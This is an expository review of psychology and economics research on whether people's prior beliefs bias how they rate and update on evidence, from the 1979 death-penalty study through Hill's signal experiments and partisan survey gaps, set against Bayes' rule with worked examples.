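Readers have more to interpret in a written study than in a table. Even if the figures are clear, they have to judge whether the researchers compared the right places, left out a rival explanation or chose a misleading period. Most research on how beliefs affect these judgments follows the design of Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 experiment on the death penalty.

The researchers selected 48 undergraduates with strong opinions, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found that the penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not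 explain the findings. For each study, students first read a brief statement of the result, then a description of the study's procedure, criticisms of the study and its authors' replies.

The students rated how well each study was carried out and how convincing it was. Both sides gave better ratings to the study that agreed with them, and cited flaws in the other study to explain why. Asked after reading both studies how their views had changed since the start of the experiment, supporters said they now favoured the death penalty more, and opponents said they favoured it less.

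The evidence for biased assimilation is stronger than the evidence for polarization. The researchers asked students to report how their attitudes had changed, instead of measuring those attitudes before and after and comparing them. A student who has just criticized an opposing study may say "more in favour" but mean "still in favour". The experiment also had no control group that read nothing, or read about something else, to show how students would have answered without the evidence. Because all the students had strong views, the experiment could not show how people with moderate views respond.

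According to Fryer and colleagues, Miller and colleagues (1993) found that the amount of polarization depended on whether people reported their own change or the researchers inferred it from what they wrote afterwards. Kuhn and Lao (1996) found that some people polarized while others did not. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, randomly assigned people to different evidence in three large survey experiments, one on the death penalty, and found no sign that unwelcome information pushed people further towards their original view. This is a better test than self-reported change because random assignment isolates the effect of the evidence.

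Biased ratings can therefore exist without polarization, as the earlier model of doubt about a source predicts.

### "Consider the opposite"

In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) used the same materials to test a remedy. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Telling students to be objective made little difference, but having them consider the opposite result largely removed both the biased ratings and the reported polarization.

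The comparison suggests that the students weren't deliberately defending their side. If they had been, a plain request to be fair should have had more effect. They seem not to have noticed that they would have excused the same flaw in a study they liked. In Bayesian terms, the instruction makes readers think about how probable the evidence would be if they were wrong, the half of the likelihood ratio that is easier to neglect.

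However, equal ratings are not always correct, since a surprising result can justify some extra doubt. The instruction is most useful when readers are judging whether a procedure is sound as described, because the result has little bearing on that. If they are deciding how much to believe the result, they can judge the procedure first and then apply their prior once.

### A larger experiment with real research

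Fryer and colleagues designed their experiment to test the model of double updating. They recruited 608 people online, without selecting for strong opinions. Participants first rated, from −8 to 8, their belief that human activity causes rising temperatures or that the death penalty deters murder. They then read six summaries of real research on that topic, rated what each one showed on a similar scale, and rated their belief again. They repeated these steps for the other topic. They couldn't return to a summary after reading it, so they rated it from memory.

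People's ratings of the summaries leaned towards their prior beliefs. For each point of belief, the average rating rose by 0.05 to 0.13 points, depending on the topic and the kind of summary. Moving across the whole belief scale therefore shifts a rating by about one to two points. Fryer and colleagues put the shift at 0.8 standard deviations. The topic and the direction of the summary affected ratings far more than belief did, since people rated summaries that supported human-caused warming at about 5.4 on average and those that opposed it at about −3.9.

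These leanings are compatible with Bayes' rule, as Fryer and colleagues acknowledge. They base their case for double updating on how beliefs changed after participants read the summaries. Beliefs became significantly more spread out on climate change, but not on the death penalty. The average rating of the summaries was close to zero on both topics, so the researchers also counted people whose belief ended further from zero than it began. They made up 23% of participants for climate change, 31% for the death penalty and 46% for at least one of the two.

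Beliefs spread out more on climate change, even though fewer people became more extreme on that topic. About nine participants in ten began at zero or above on the climate scale. If some of them moved towards the middle after reading the opposing summaries and others stayed where they were, beliefs would spread out without anyone becoming more extreme. Some people would also have given more extreme answers by chance, because people don't give exactly the same answer twice. A group that answered the belief question twice without reading anything in between would have shown how many.

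Fryer and colleagues noticed another pattern that their model doesn't explain. Among people who believed in human-caused warming, each extra point of belief raised ratings of supporting summaries by 0.28, but ratings of opposing summaries by only 0.04. The researchers suggest that people may skew evidence they agree with towards their beliefs but read contrary evidence more accurately, which is the reverse of the usual account of bias.

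A simpler explanation is that some people habitually choose extreme answers. Someone who picks 8 for a belief may also tend to pick 8 for a supporting summary and −8 for an opposing one. This habit would increase the apparent effect of belief for supporting summaries and reduce it for opposing ones. A belief effect of 0.16 and a habit effect of 0.12 would produce both figures, since 0.16 + 0.12 is 0.28 and 0.16 − 0.12 is 0.04. The same calculation gives a habit effect between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other three groups (people who doubted human-caused warming, and people on each side of the death penalty question). Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how often each person chooses extreme answers on unrelated questions.

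In both this experiment and the 1979 one, people brought their own beliefs, so believers and doubters may have differed in what they knew about the topic. Darley and Gross (1983), whose study Fryer and colleagues describe, avoided this problem by creating the expectation themselves. Participants watched a video of a schoolgirl playing in either a poor area or a middle-class one. Some in each group then watched a second video, the same for both groups, in which she got some of a teacher's questions right and some wrong. On four of eight measures, the two groups' ratings were further apart among people who had watched the second video than among those who had not. The basic Bayesian model predicts that the second video would bring the groups' ratings closer together. A richer model might explain the result, for example if the two groups made different assumptions about how hard the questions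 were.

### Scientists judging a study of telepathy

Training in research does not remove the effect of belief on ratings. Koehler (1993) gave 297 science graduate students background information that created weak, moderate or strong beliefs about invented topics. The students then rated reports that agreed with those beliefs higher in quality, and the difference was larger when the beliefs were stronger, as the Bayesian model predicts.

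Koehler then sent a survey to 195 parapsychologists and 131 members of sceptics' organisations, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. Each evaluated an invented but typical report of a ganzfeld experiment, in which a relaxed "receiver" tries to pick up an image that a "sender" in another room is looking at (ersby, 2013, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*). Koehler varied whether the result favoured telepathy and whether the methods were good, for example in how the experimenters randomised the images and kept the sender and receiver apart.

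Both groups gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their views. This effect was larger among sceptics, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. With only about 40 sceptics spread over four versions of the report, the survey could detect such a difference only if it was large. Response rates were also low, and people with stronger feelings may have been more likely to reply.

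Koehler found that belief influenced general judgements, such as overall quality, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. This fits a Bayesian explanation, because a surprising result is a reason to suspect that something went wrong in a study but only weak evidence that any particular step was flawed. Koehler concluded that the pattern might be defensible on Bayesian grounds, but also gave reasons for scientists not to judge research this way. One drawback is that if reviewers reject studies because the results are surprising, a field may never collect the evidence that would correct a mistaken belief.

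### How to detect an unjustified rating

Rating a surprising study lower is not in itself an error, but the reduction can be too large. To find out, researchers need to know how much the reader trusted that kind of study before seeing the result, and how sure the reader was of the claim. If the study is like the source in the earlier example, equally likely to be 90% accurate or just guessing, Bayes' rule gives these levels of trust:

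| Belief in the claim | Trust before the result | Trust if the result agrees | Trust if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 54% | 46% |
| 90% | 50% | 62% | 26% |

A reader who is 90% sure can justify a large difference between the two ratings, but one who is 60% sure can justify only a small one and would be overreacting if their trust also fell to 26%. The 1979 experiment recorded which side each student was on, but not how probable they thought deterrence was or how much they trusted each method beforehand, so we can't tell whether their ratings were too far apart, too close together or right.

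The table also implies that disagreement should change trust more than agreement does. The reader who is 90% sure expects the study to agree, so agreement raises trust by only 12 points while disagreement lowers it by 24. If this reader's trust changed equally in both cases, they would be departing from Bayes' rule. Researchers can test this by showing some readers the method without the result. Koehler did so only with parapsychologists, and a seven-point rating of quality doesn't translate directly into a probability that the study is reliable.

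Researchers cannot tell from ratings alone whether readers make the further mistake that Lord, Ross and Lepper objected to, which is giving a study a low rating because of a belief and then using that rating to strengthen the belief. They would have to ask readers how probable they think the claim is before and after reading the study, and compare the change with what each reader's own prior and initial trust in the study imply.

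## Experiments that measure priors, evidence and updating together

A few experiments record how probable people think a claim is, show them evidence of known strength, and then ask again. This is the strictest test of Bayesian reasoning, because any change of belief can be made to fit Bayes' rule if we don't know how strong the person thinks the evidence is. Suppose someone reads a report in favour of a claim and their belief in it falls from 60% to 40%. Their odds have gone from 3:2 to 2:3, which is correct if they give the report a likelihood ratio of 4/9, perhaps because they think only a desperate advocate would publish it. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, points out that most evidence of political bias rests on the assumption that everyone considers the same news equally strong evidence.

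### Learning political facts from a computer

Hill avoided this assumption by telling people how reliable the evidence was. In the main experiment, 990 American adults judged statements such as "median household income fell by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012", which was true and reflected badly on President Obama. Each person judged one statement that would favour the Democrats if true and one that would favour the Republicans. They gave the probability that a statement was true, from 0 to 100, then received four signals from the computer, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. Each signal was either "true" or "false", and participants knew that signals were right three times in four on average. Earlier signals stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them.

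Participants earned more, on average, if they reported their beliefs honestly. In the usual version of this payment method, the computer offers a lottery with a randomly chosen chance of winning. If that chance is higher than the probability the person reported, they play the lottery. Otherwise, they win if the statement is true. Someone who believes a statement is 70% likely but reports 90% might therefore miss a lottery with an 80% chance of winning and be left with a bet they think has a 70% chance.

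Taking logarithms of the odds form of Bayes' rule turns it into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

A "true" signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3, and a "false" signal has a ratio of 1/3. Hill put these known values into a regression:

log posterior odds = δ × (log prior odds) + β × (log likelihood ratio) + error

For a perfect Bayesian, δ and β both equal one. If β is below one, people respond too little to the signal, which is called conservatism. If δ is below one, they lose part of their earlier belief at each step and drift towards 50%. A larger β for signals that agree with the initial belief than for signals that disagree would show a bias towards that belief. A negative β for disagreeing signals would mean that people updated in the opposite direction to the signal.

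| Signals | δ (weight on the prior) | β (weight on the signal) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agreeing with the initial belief | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| Disagreeing with the initial belief | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Hill concludes that people are cautious Bayesians who respond to signals about 73% as much as they should, with a modest bias towards their initial beliefs. They did not polarize. On the income statement, Democrats' average belief rose from 50% to 70% and Republicans' from 63% to 74%, which narrowed the gap from 13 points to 3. Both groups still learned too little. Three "true" signals and one "false" one should raise a belief of 58%, the initial average for all participants, to about 92%, but the final average was 74%.

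Among people with the same initial beliefs, Democrats and Republicans were no more biased than independents, although people who called themselves liberal or conservative were more biased than moderates. In a second experiment, 395 people judged a political statement and one about the length of a winter day in Doha. The difference in β between agreeing and disagreeing signals was 0.44 for politics and 0.31 for Doha. Few people can have cared about day length in Doha, so most of the bias on the political statement probably doesn't come from political motives.

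### How much the coefficients can tell us

The 73% figure measures only the response to the signal. People's final beliefs also depend on how much weight they give their prior. This table applies Hill's separate coefficients for agreeing and disagreeing signals to two starting beliefs.

| Belief before | Signal | Belief after, by Bayes' rule | Belief after, by Hill's coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
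| 60% | Agrees | 82% | 80% |
| 60% | Disagrees | 33% | 40% |
| 80% | Agrees | 92% | 87% |
| 80% | Disagrees | 57% | 55% |

A person who starts at 60% lowers their estimate too little after a signal against it, as one would expect from confirmation bias. A person who starts at 80% lowers it slightly too much, because the drift towards 50% outweighs the weak response to the signal. These results therefore don't show that confident people defended their beliefs.

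The difference between agreeing and disagreeing signals could also be partly a statistical artefact. If people's stated priors are imperfect measures of what they believe, the regression will underestimate δ. The estimate of β will then include some of the prior's missing influence, making it too high for agreeing signals, which point the same way as the prior, and too low for disagreeing signals, which point the other way. Hill showed people their previous answer each time, which should have reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

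Averages also hide large differences between people. In about 24% of the political contests, the participant never changed their answer. Of the 911 people whose answers varied enough for Hill to estimate an individual β, 63% had a β below one, so more than a third responded at least as strongly as Bayes' rule requires.

Even in this experiment, participants may not have believed what Hill told them about the signals. Someone who suspected that about a quarter of the signals were random would treat the computer as right 69% of the time instead of 75%, and would have a β of 0.73 while following Bayes' rule exactly.

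### Beliefs about correlations before and after a graph

When people read a graph, the plotted data supply the likelihood, provided the reader accepts them as a fair sample. In *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement*, Karduni, Markant and colleagues (2020) asked people to tilt a line to show how strongly they thought two real variables were related, then widen a cone around it to cover the plausible alternatives. This gave both the centre and the spread of each person's prior, which the studies of labelled scatterplots had lacked. People then saw a scatterplot and set the line and cone again.

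In the last of three studies, with 267 people, the researchers set the correlation in each plot either 0.25 or 1.0 away from the one the person had said they expected, so someone who expected 0.6 might see −0.4. The plots had 10 or 100 dots. Some people also saw a line marking the most likely correlation in the population, while others saw a cone or an animation that showed how uncertain it was.

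The researchers compared people's final beliefs with the predictions of two Bayesian models, one that started from each person's stated prior and one that started from an uninformative prior. The second model generally predicted people's answers better. People gave too little weight to their stated priors, similar to what the low δ in Hill's regression suggests.

This seems to conflict with the finding that beliefs bias people's estimates of what a scatterplot shows. But participants in those experiments estimated the relationship in the sample, while participants here estimated the relationship in the world, where the prior should count for more. They may have answered the question about the world by copying what they had just seen in the sample. The line drawn on the plot would have made this easy, although the Bayesian model with no prior opinion also predicted average beliefs better in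 an earlier study where some plots had no line. Karduni and colleagues suggest that people may have been less sure of their prior beliefs than their cones implied, in which case it was reasonable to give those priors little weight.

Showing uncertainty brought people closer to Bayes' rule. For each extra unit of distance between the prior and the data, beliefs moved by 0.73 with the line alone and about 0.61 with the cone. When the data conflicted with expectations, the Bayesian model that used people's own priors did about as well as the one that assumed no prior opinion, but only with the cone. The researchers had expected confirmation bias to produce the smaller change with the cone, but their results suggest that it may be a better balance between old beliefs and new data.

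### Why large samples persuade too little

A large survey should leave a reader almost certain of the figure it reports. In *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020) tested this with 4,800 people. Some saw that 42% of residents in assisted living had dementia, and others that 37% of Americans thought third-trimester abortion should always be illegal. The researchers told them the figure came from a survey of either 158 or 5,208 people. Two-thirds of participants gave a best guess and a range before seeing the data, and everyone gave both afterwards.

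People's updated best guesses were often close to the Bayesian answer, but most people were still underconfident in them, especially after seeing the large sample. About 30% of those who saw the small sample were overconfident, compared with less than 17% of those who saw the large one.

One explanation is what economists call non-belief in the law of large numbers. The law says that the proportion in a random sample gets closer to the true proportion as the sample grows. People who don't fully believe it act as if every sample came from a rate slightly different from the true one, an error that more data cannot remove. In symbols, they replace the sampling variance p(1 − p)/n with

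p(1 − p)/n + v

where v is a constant. With p = 0.42, the correct margin of error (for 95% confidence) is 7.7 points for 158 people and 1.3 points for 5,208. If the extra error has a standard deviation of 2 points, these become 8.6 and 4.1. The reader is nearly right about the small sample but about three times too unsure about the large one.

A sensible reader might use the same equation. Real surveys can be wrong because of who answers, how the question is worded or who paid for it, and a larger sample fixes none of these problems. Kim and colleagues' Bayesian standard allows only for sampling error. They found that more people gave too much weight to their priors on abortion, the topic on which participants were slightly more likely to suspect that someone had manipulated the data. So some of this conservatism may be reasonable distrust.

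Another possibility is that readers don't register how large the sample is. In an earlier study, *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (2019), people saw an estimate based on 750,000 cases and later judged the sample size. The median answer was about 216. Among people who had seen an animated display of the estimate's uncertainty, it was 734, still about a thousand times too low. If people think that a sample of 750,000 contains a few hundred cases, their weak response comes from a mistaken likelihood, and they may be applying Bayes' rule correctly.

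The remedy depends on the cause of the reader's extra doubt. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) suggests showing analysts smaller samples more often. If the reader in the example above saw the 5,208 cases as 33 samples of 158, and treated the extra error as independent in each one, their margin of error would fall from 4.1 points to 1.5, close to the correct 1.3. But if the doubt was about a flaw shared by the whole survey, splitting the data would make the reader overconfident.

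Kim and colleagues also found that people as a group came closer to Bayes' rule when they stated a prior first. This is a problem for all research that measures people's priors, because asking for a prior may make people reason better than they ordinarily do.

### Overreaction to weak evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. They explain this by proposing that people know which way a piece of evidence points but are unsure how much it should change their beliefs.

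If people have only a noisy sense of how strong a signal is, their response will be pulled towards the strength of a typical signal. Suppose that a typical signal has a likelihood ratio of 5/3, which means it is right five times in eight, and that people go halfway (in logarithms) from the true ratio to the typical one. The ratio they use is then

√(true ratio × 5/3)

Take a weak signal that is right 55% of the time. Its true ratio is 1.22, but people treat it as 1.43. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 55%, but moves to 59%. A strong signal that is right 90% of the time has a true ratio of 9, which people treat as 3.9, so they move to 79% instead of 90%. For signals that are right three times in four, as in Hill's experiment, the ratio they use is 2.24 instead of 3. That gives a β of 0.73. (The typical ratio in this example was chosen to match Hill's figure, so the match isn't evidence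 for the explanation.)

People can overreact to weak evidence and still rely on their priors most when evidence is weak. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a claim and receives a signal against it. If the signal is weak, they should drop to 88%, but they overreact and drop to 86%. If it is strong, they should drop to 50%, but they underreact and drop only to 70%. Their belief stays closer to the prior after the weak signal, even though the prior influences them slightly less than it should in that case and much more than it should when the signal is strong.

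Noise can produce both patterns, but it affects a different quantity in each. When a reader can't see a correlation clearly, their estimate moves towards the correlation they expected. When they can't tell how strong the evidence is, their response moves towards its usual size. This second process exaggerates weak evidence for a belief as much as weak evidence against it, so it can't explain why people would respond differently to equally strong signals that agree or disagree with their beliefs.

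### Settling on one reading

Unlike the signals in these experiments, the evidence in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence* (Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton, 2018) had two possible meanings. In the study's scenario, nations X and Y have each tested six missiles. X succeeded once and Y succeeded four times. Another missile then detonates on their border, and the two nations are equally likely to have launched it. Participants said whether they would change their estimate of each nation's ability.

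When people were asked no further questions about who launched the missile, 35% raised their estimate for Y only, 14% raised both equally, and 12.5% raised both but Y more. About 21% changed neither, mostly because they didn't know whose missile it was. Dewitt and colleagues treat an equal increase as correct and a larger increase for Y as a sign of double updating, which means counting the prior twice.

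An equal increase is correct if the nations had succeeded two and four times, as in the researchers' worked example. It is not quite correct for the records that participants saw. If every success rate was equally likely at the outset, X's expected rate is 25% and Y's is 62.5%, so there is a 71% chance that the missile was Y's. If it was, Y's expected rate rises by 4.2 points. If it was X's, X's rate rises by 8.3 points, because a success is more surprising from X. Multiplying each rise by its probability gives

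Y: 0.71 × 4.2 = 3.0 points

X: 0.29 × 8.3 = 2.4 points

People who raised both estimates but raised Y's slightly more may therefore have been right, and the experiment provides little evidence of double updating in that form.

Raising only the estimate for Y is a clear error, and a more common one. When the researchers asked other participants how likely it was that each nation had launched the missile, nearly all gave probabilities short of certainty, averaging 78% for Y. Yet about a third of them then updated as if Y had certainly launched it. Some even wrote that Y now had five successes in seven attempts. In Fryer and colleagues' model of double updating, people likewise store an unclear item as if it were clear. If people did this repeatedly, the nation with the better record would get the credit for every unclaimed success.

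Settling on one reading also gives wishes more influence. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) showed 193 students two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y filled with purple and orange balls. The computer picked a cart and an urn at random and drew a ball, and students judged how likely it was that the ball came from an urn X. In one problem, the shares of purple balls were:

| | Urn X | Urn Y |
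|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% |

A purple ball has a 74% chance of having come from urn X if it was drawn from cart A, but a 29% chance if it was drawn from cart B. A Bayesian averages these two figures, weighting each by how likely its cart is given the ball, and estimates 49%. Someone who instead picks the cart that best explains the ball will choose B, where 60% of balls are purple compared with 47.5% in A, and estimate 29%.

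Qiao classified 132 students as Bayesian, 33 as choosing the best-fitting cart and 28 as ignoring the ball, based on their answers when both urns paid the same. In another set of problems, students earned more if the computer had picked urn X, which gave them a reason to hope for X but no evidence for it. Belief in X rose by 8.4 percentage points among those who chose the best-fitting cart and by 0.5 points among the Bayesians, but the Bayesians' increase was not statistically reliable.

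In Qiao's model, a person who hopes for X gives it extra weight when judging how well each cart explains the ball. In the example, counting X about 1.7 times as heavily would make cart A seem to fit better, and the person's belief in X would jump from 29% to at least 74%, whereas a Bayesian's belief would rise gradually. When one cart fits much better than the other, switching carts might require a weight of 3.2, so wishes should have more effect when the two explanations fit almost equally well. The estimates were in the predicted direction, but none was statistically significant. Only 33 people chose a single cart, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

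### Less divergence than Bayes' rule requires

People who keep few possibilities in mind don't always polarize more. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025) repeated Jern and colleagues' medical problem with 314 people. In one version, two contradictory test results should make people surer of the class of disease they already thought more likely, so the beliefs of two people who had seen different charts should move further apart.

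As in the original experiment, more people became surer in this version than in a control group (45% compared with 31%). But Gelpí and colleagues also measured how much each person changed, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average change was only about 2 points greater than in the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. An ideal reasoner who began with the 65% shown in the chart would have moved by about 35 points. People did become much less sure when the results should have made them less sure.

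The researchers compared people's answers with several models, and the one that matched best can consider only two candidate diseases at a time. Such a reasoner sometimes updates too much and sometimes too little, but on average it updates less than an ideal one. In this task, failing to polarize was a mistake, so the amount of polarization in a group doesn't by itself show how well its members reason.

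### Payouts that never came

A prior can also affect what people think is possible. In *The Influence of Initial Beliefs on Judgments of Probability*, Yu and Lagnado (2012) had 53 people play two simulated slot machines that paid between 0 and 10 pence. Half saw an accurate table of payouts, while the others saw one that also listed 15, 20, 25 and 100 pence, which never occurred. Participants drew pie charts to show how likely they thought each payout was, before playing and after 30 and 80 plays.

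The average estimates in the second group moved towards the payouts they had seen, but 16 of these 26 people still included at least one of the false payouts after 30 plays, and 8 did after 80. Even 80 plays are weak evidence against a rare prize. If a machine paid 100 pence once in a hundred plays on average, there would be a 45% chance of not seeing that payout in 80 plays. If the payout had a 5% chance on each play, the chance of not seeing it would be less than 2%. People who kept a thin slice of the pie for the jackpot could therefore be following Bayes' rule, but those who kept a large one could not.

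Eight people in this group also said that playing required skill, compared with one person in the group with the accurate table. The odds of saying so were eight times as high among people who had included a false payout. If winning the larger prizes takes skill, a run of small payouts is evidence about the player and only weak evidence about the machine. Yu and Lagnado controlled what people saw but not how they thought the machines worked. Someone who believes in skill assigns a different likelihood to every result and can keep believing in the jackpot, much as someone who doubts a source can keep a belief after an unwelcome report. The researchers asked about skill only at the end, so they could not tell which belief came first.

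### What clear signals leave out

Hill told participants how accurate the signals were, so they didn't have to read a table, judge a method or decide whether the author was honest. In the death penalty experiment, supporters and opponents differed in those judgements. Hill's results show that people can combine clear evidence with their beliefs reasonably well, even on political subjects, but not how fairly they would interpret a study whose reliability they had to work out for themselves.

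Hill's participants also saw every signal, whether or not they liked it. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to read, and they often see a report alongside someone's argument for dismissing it. Hill thinks the clear questions and the payments for accuracy may have made people learn better than usual. But stating and betting on probabilities was unfamiliar, and people may do better with kinds of information they have years of practice using.

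The payments also limit which beliefs researchers can study this way. Hill could reward accurate beliefs about household income because official figures settled the question. Researchers still disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder, so nobody could pay people for accurate beliefs about it.

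## Real disputes and claims that are hard to test

Researchers can also study beliefs through records of real disputes, but they can't control the evidence people see. A pollster can ask Democrats and Republicans the same question every year, but can't decide what they read between polls or how much they trust it.

### Do partisans' opinions move together?

Gerber and Green compared how Democrats, Republicans and independents rated the president in Gallup polls from 1953 to 1988. The groups' approval levels differed but rose and fell at about the same time. Yearly changes in approval among Democrats and Republicans had a correlation of 0.77.

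Gerber and Green used independents as a benchmark because independents have less reason to interpret the news in a biased way. Partisans' approval followed that of independents even when the news was bad for their own party, which it would not have done if partisans had ignored that news. When the news was good for their party, Democrats' approval moved 1.09 times as much as independents' approval (measured in log odds), and when it was bad, 0.97 times as much. For Republicans, both figures were 1.11.

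These results suggest that partisans don't ignore bad news altogether, but they may still discount it. With only 29 yearly changes, the estimates are so imprecise that Democrats could have discounted bad news by as much as 40%. Gerber and Green add that yearly averages might miss a bias that lasts only a few weeks.

Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, objected that the opinions of unbiased Bayesians would not usually move in parallel. The basic model predicts that equally confident groups will converge, so a constant gap between them needs explaining.

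To look for the explanation, Bartels used surveys that interviewed the same people several times. In one of them, people rated how well the first President Bush was handling the economy, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ratings fell sharply between the summer of 1991 and the autumn of 1992, but the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats hardly changed, going from 0.84 to 0.83. Bartels fitted this equation:

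rating in 1992 = −0.538 + 0.622 × (rating in 1991) + 0.155 × (party)

Party runs from −1 for strong Democrats to 1 for strong Republicans. Without the party term, the gap between the two groups would have shrunk from 0.84 to 0.52 (0.622 × 0.84). Because the groups are 2 points apart on the party scale, the party term adds 2 × 0.155, or 0.31, bringing the gap back to 0.83. In this account, the two groups seem to move in parallel because a partisan effect cancels out their convergence. Bartels found an effect in the same direction in 83 of 92 such analyses, including ratings of how knowledgeable President Carter was.

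The political scientist John Bullock argued in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (2009) that learning need not bring Bayesians closer together, so continued disagreement is never clear evidence of bias. Their views can even move further apart if some are more certain than others. Suppose one person confidently rates a president at 0, another tentatively rates the president at 1, and new evidence points to 3. If the first moves a tenth of the way to 3 and the second moves halfway, they end at 0.3 and 2, and the gap grows from 1 to 1.7. A president's performance also changes over time, so there may be no fixed truth for the two to agree on.

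People may also want different things from a president. Gerber and Green compare this to a college dormitory where half the students like Mexican food and half don't. Mixed reviews of the tacos wouldn't show that anyone had misperceived them. In Bartels's equation, 62.2% of the old gap between the parties carries over each period and another 0.31 is added. The gap therefore holds steady at 0.31/(1 − 0.622), or 0.82, almost exactly the gap in the surveys. A lasting difference in what the two parties value would produce the same numbers as a lasting difference in how they see events, so the equation can't distinguish differing values from bias.

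### Disagreement about plain facts

Differences in values can't easily explain disagreement about whether prices rose faster or slower. US inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 4.1% in 1988. In a 1988 survey that Bartels analysed, more than half of strong Democrats said inflation had become worse over those years, and fewer than 8% said it was much better. Among strong Republicans, 13% said it was worse and 47% said it was much better. In 2000, after eight years of a Democratic president, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say the budget deficit had shrunk.

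Jerit and Barabas (2012), in *Partisan Perceptual Bias and the Information Environment*, found a similar pattern in 205 factual questions from 43 surveys. Democrats answered 45% of questions correctly when the answer reflected well on their party and 35% when it reflected badly. For Republicans, the figures were 52% and 43%. Jerit and Barabas conclude that heavy news coverage widens the gap, but the simple averages show this only for Democrats, whose gap was 10 points overall and 12 on heavily covered topics. The Republican gap was 9 points overall and 4 on heavily covered topics, although only six questions on those topics reflected badly on Republicans.

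A Bayesian who never saw the inflation figures and expects Republican presidents to manage the economy badly could give wrong answers like these, because they would have only that prior to go on. Bartels would still call this bias, but accepts that it may sometimes be rational. The surveys didn't record what people had read or how sure they were, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap Bayes' rule would justify.

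People may also say things they don't believe. Gerber and Green asked whether Democrats who called the economy healthy under a Democratic president also spent more money. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) tested for insincere answers by paying people small amounts for answering correctly and for answering "don't know". The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

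Paying for correct answers discourages people from giving an answer that favours their party when they believe another is right, while paying for "don't know" gives people who are guessing a reason to admit it. If a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 40 cents, a person should choose "don't know" unless they are more than 40% sure of some answer. Without payment, someone who has no idea what happened to inflation can pick the answer that suits their party without losing money.

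Large gaps in unpaid surveys exaggerate how far partisans' beliefs differ. The death penalty experiment may have the same problem, because students had nothing to lose by rating an unwelcome study harshly. However, paying people for correct answers may also make them think harder, or lead them to give the answer they expect the researchers to count as correct.

### 120 teams analyse one survey

Scientists also have long disputes, and one project recorded their beliefs before and after they analysed new data. *A many-analysts approach to the relation between religiosity and well-being* (2022) gave 120 teams of researchers the same survey data from 10,535 people in 24 countries. The first question was whether religious people report higher well-being. All 99 teams whose results could be put on a common scale found a positive relationship, with a median standardized coefficient of 0.12. Before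 the analysis, 72% of teams thought the relationship was likely, and 85% thought so afterwards.

About a year later, Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, asked the teams to fill in a new questionnaire. Of the 42 teams that replied, 73.8% had thought the relationship likely before seeing the data, and 95.2% thought so afterwards. The second figure may be higher than the original 85% partly because the new questionnaire had no neutral option, whereas 11% of teams in the original survey were neutral after their analysis.

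Teams that mostly expected a result became surer of it after seeing data that supported it. This resembles confirmation bias, but a Bayesian would also have become surer. If we treat the percentages as one person's probabilities, the odds rose from 2.8 to 20, a likelihood ratio of about 7. That isn't an excessive update for a clear pattern in a large survey.

The second question provides a better test. Here the teams examined whether the relationship depends on how normal and desirable people consider religion to be in their country. Before the analysis, 71% of teams considered this likely, almost the same share as for the first question. The evidence was weaker this time, with a median coefficient of 0.039, and only 65% of the teams with comparable results found a positive effect clearly different from zero. After the analysis, the share of teams that considered the effect likely fell to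 54%. If researchers had simply become surer of whatever they expected, that share would have risen.

If prior beliefs had biased the analyses, teams with stronger expectations should have reported larger effects. Sarafoglou and colleagues found moderate evidence against such a link for the first question. They caution that nearly all the teams expected and found the same thing, which left little variation to study. The teams had also committed to a plan before working with the real data, so their beliefs had less room to affect the results than in ordinary research.

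All 120 analyses used the same survey answers, so their agreement shows that the result does not depend on one team's choices, but it is little evidence that the survey itself is sound. If religious people feel more obliged to say their lives are going well, every team will find the same relationship whether or not religious people are better off.

### How weak evidence adds up

Some claims are much harder to test than the one about religion and well-being. The evidence may be almost as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, or people may dispute the method that produced it. Testing is even harder when feedback comes late or never, or when believers can protect the claim by changing a related assumption.

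Suppose a reader puts the odds that a claim is true at 1 to 99. To reach even odds, they need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of at least 99. If each independent item has a ratio of 3, they need five items, because 3⁴ is only 81 and 3⁵ is 243. If each has a ratio of 1.2, they need 26.

Now suppose the reader dislikes the claim and reads every item at four-fifths of its proper ratio.

| Proper ratio of each item | Items needed | Ratio as the reader sees it | Items needed by this reader |
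|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 0.96 | Never gets there |

The misreading means the reader needs one extra item when the evidence is strong, but when it is weak, they count supporting evidence as opposing evidence and move further from the truth the more they read. After 26 weak items that should have brought them to even odds, their belief has fallen from 1% to about 0.35%.

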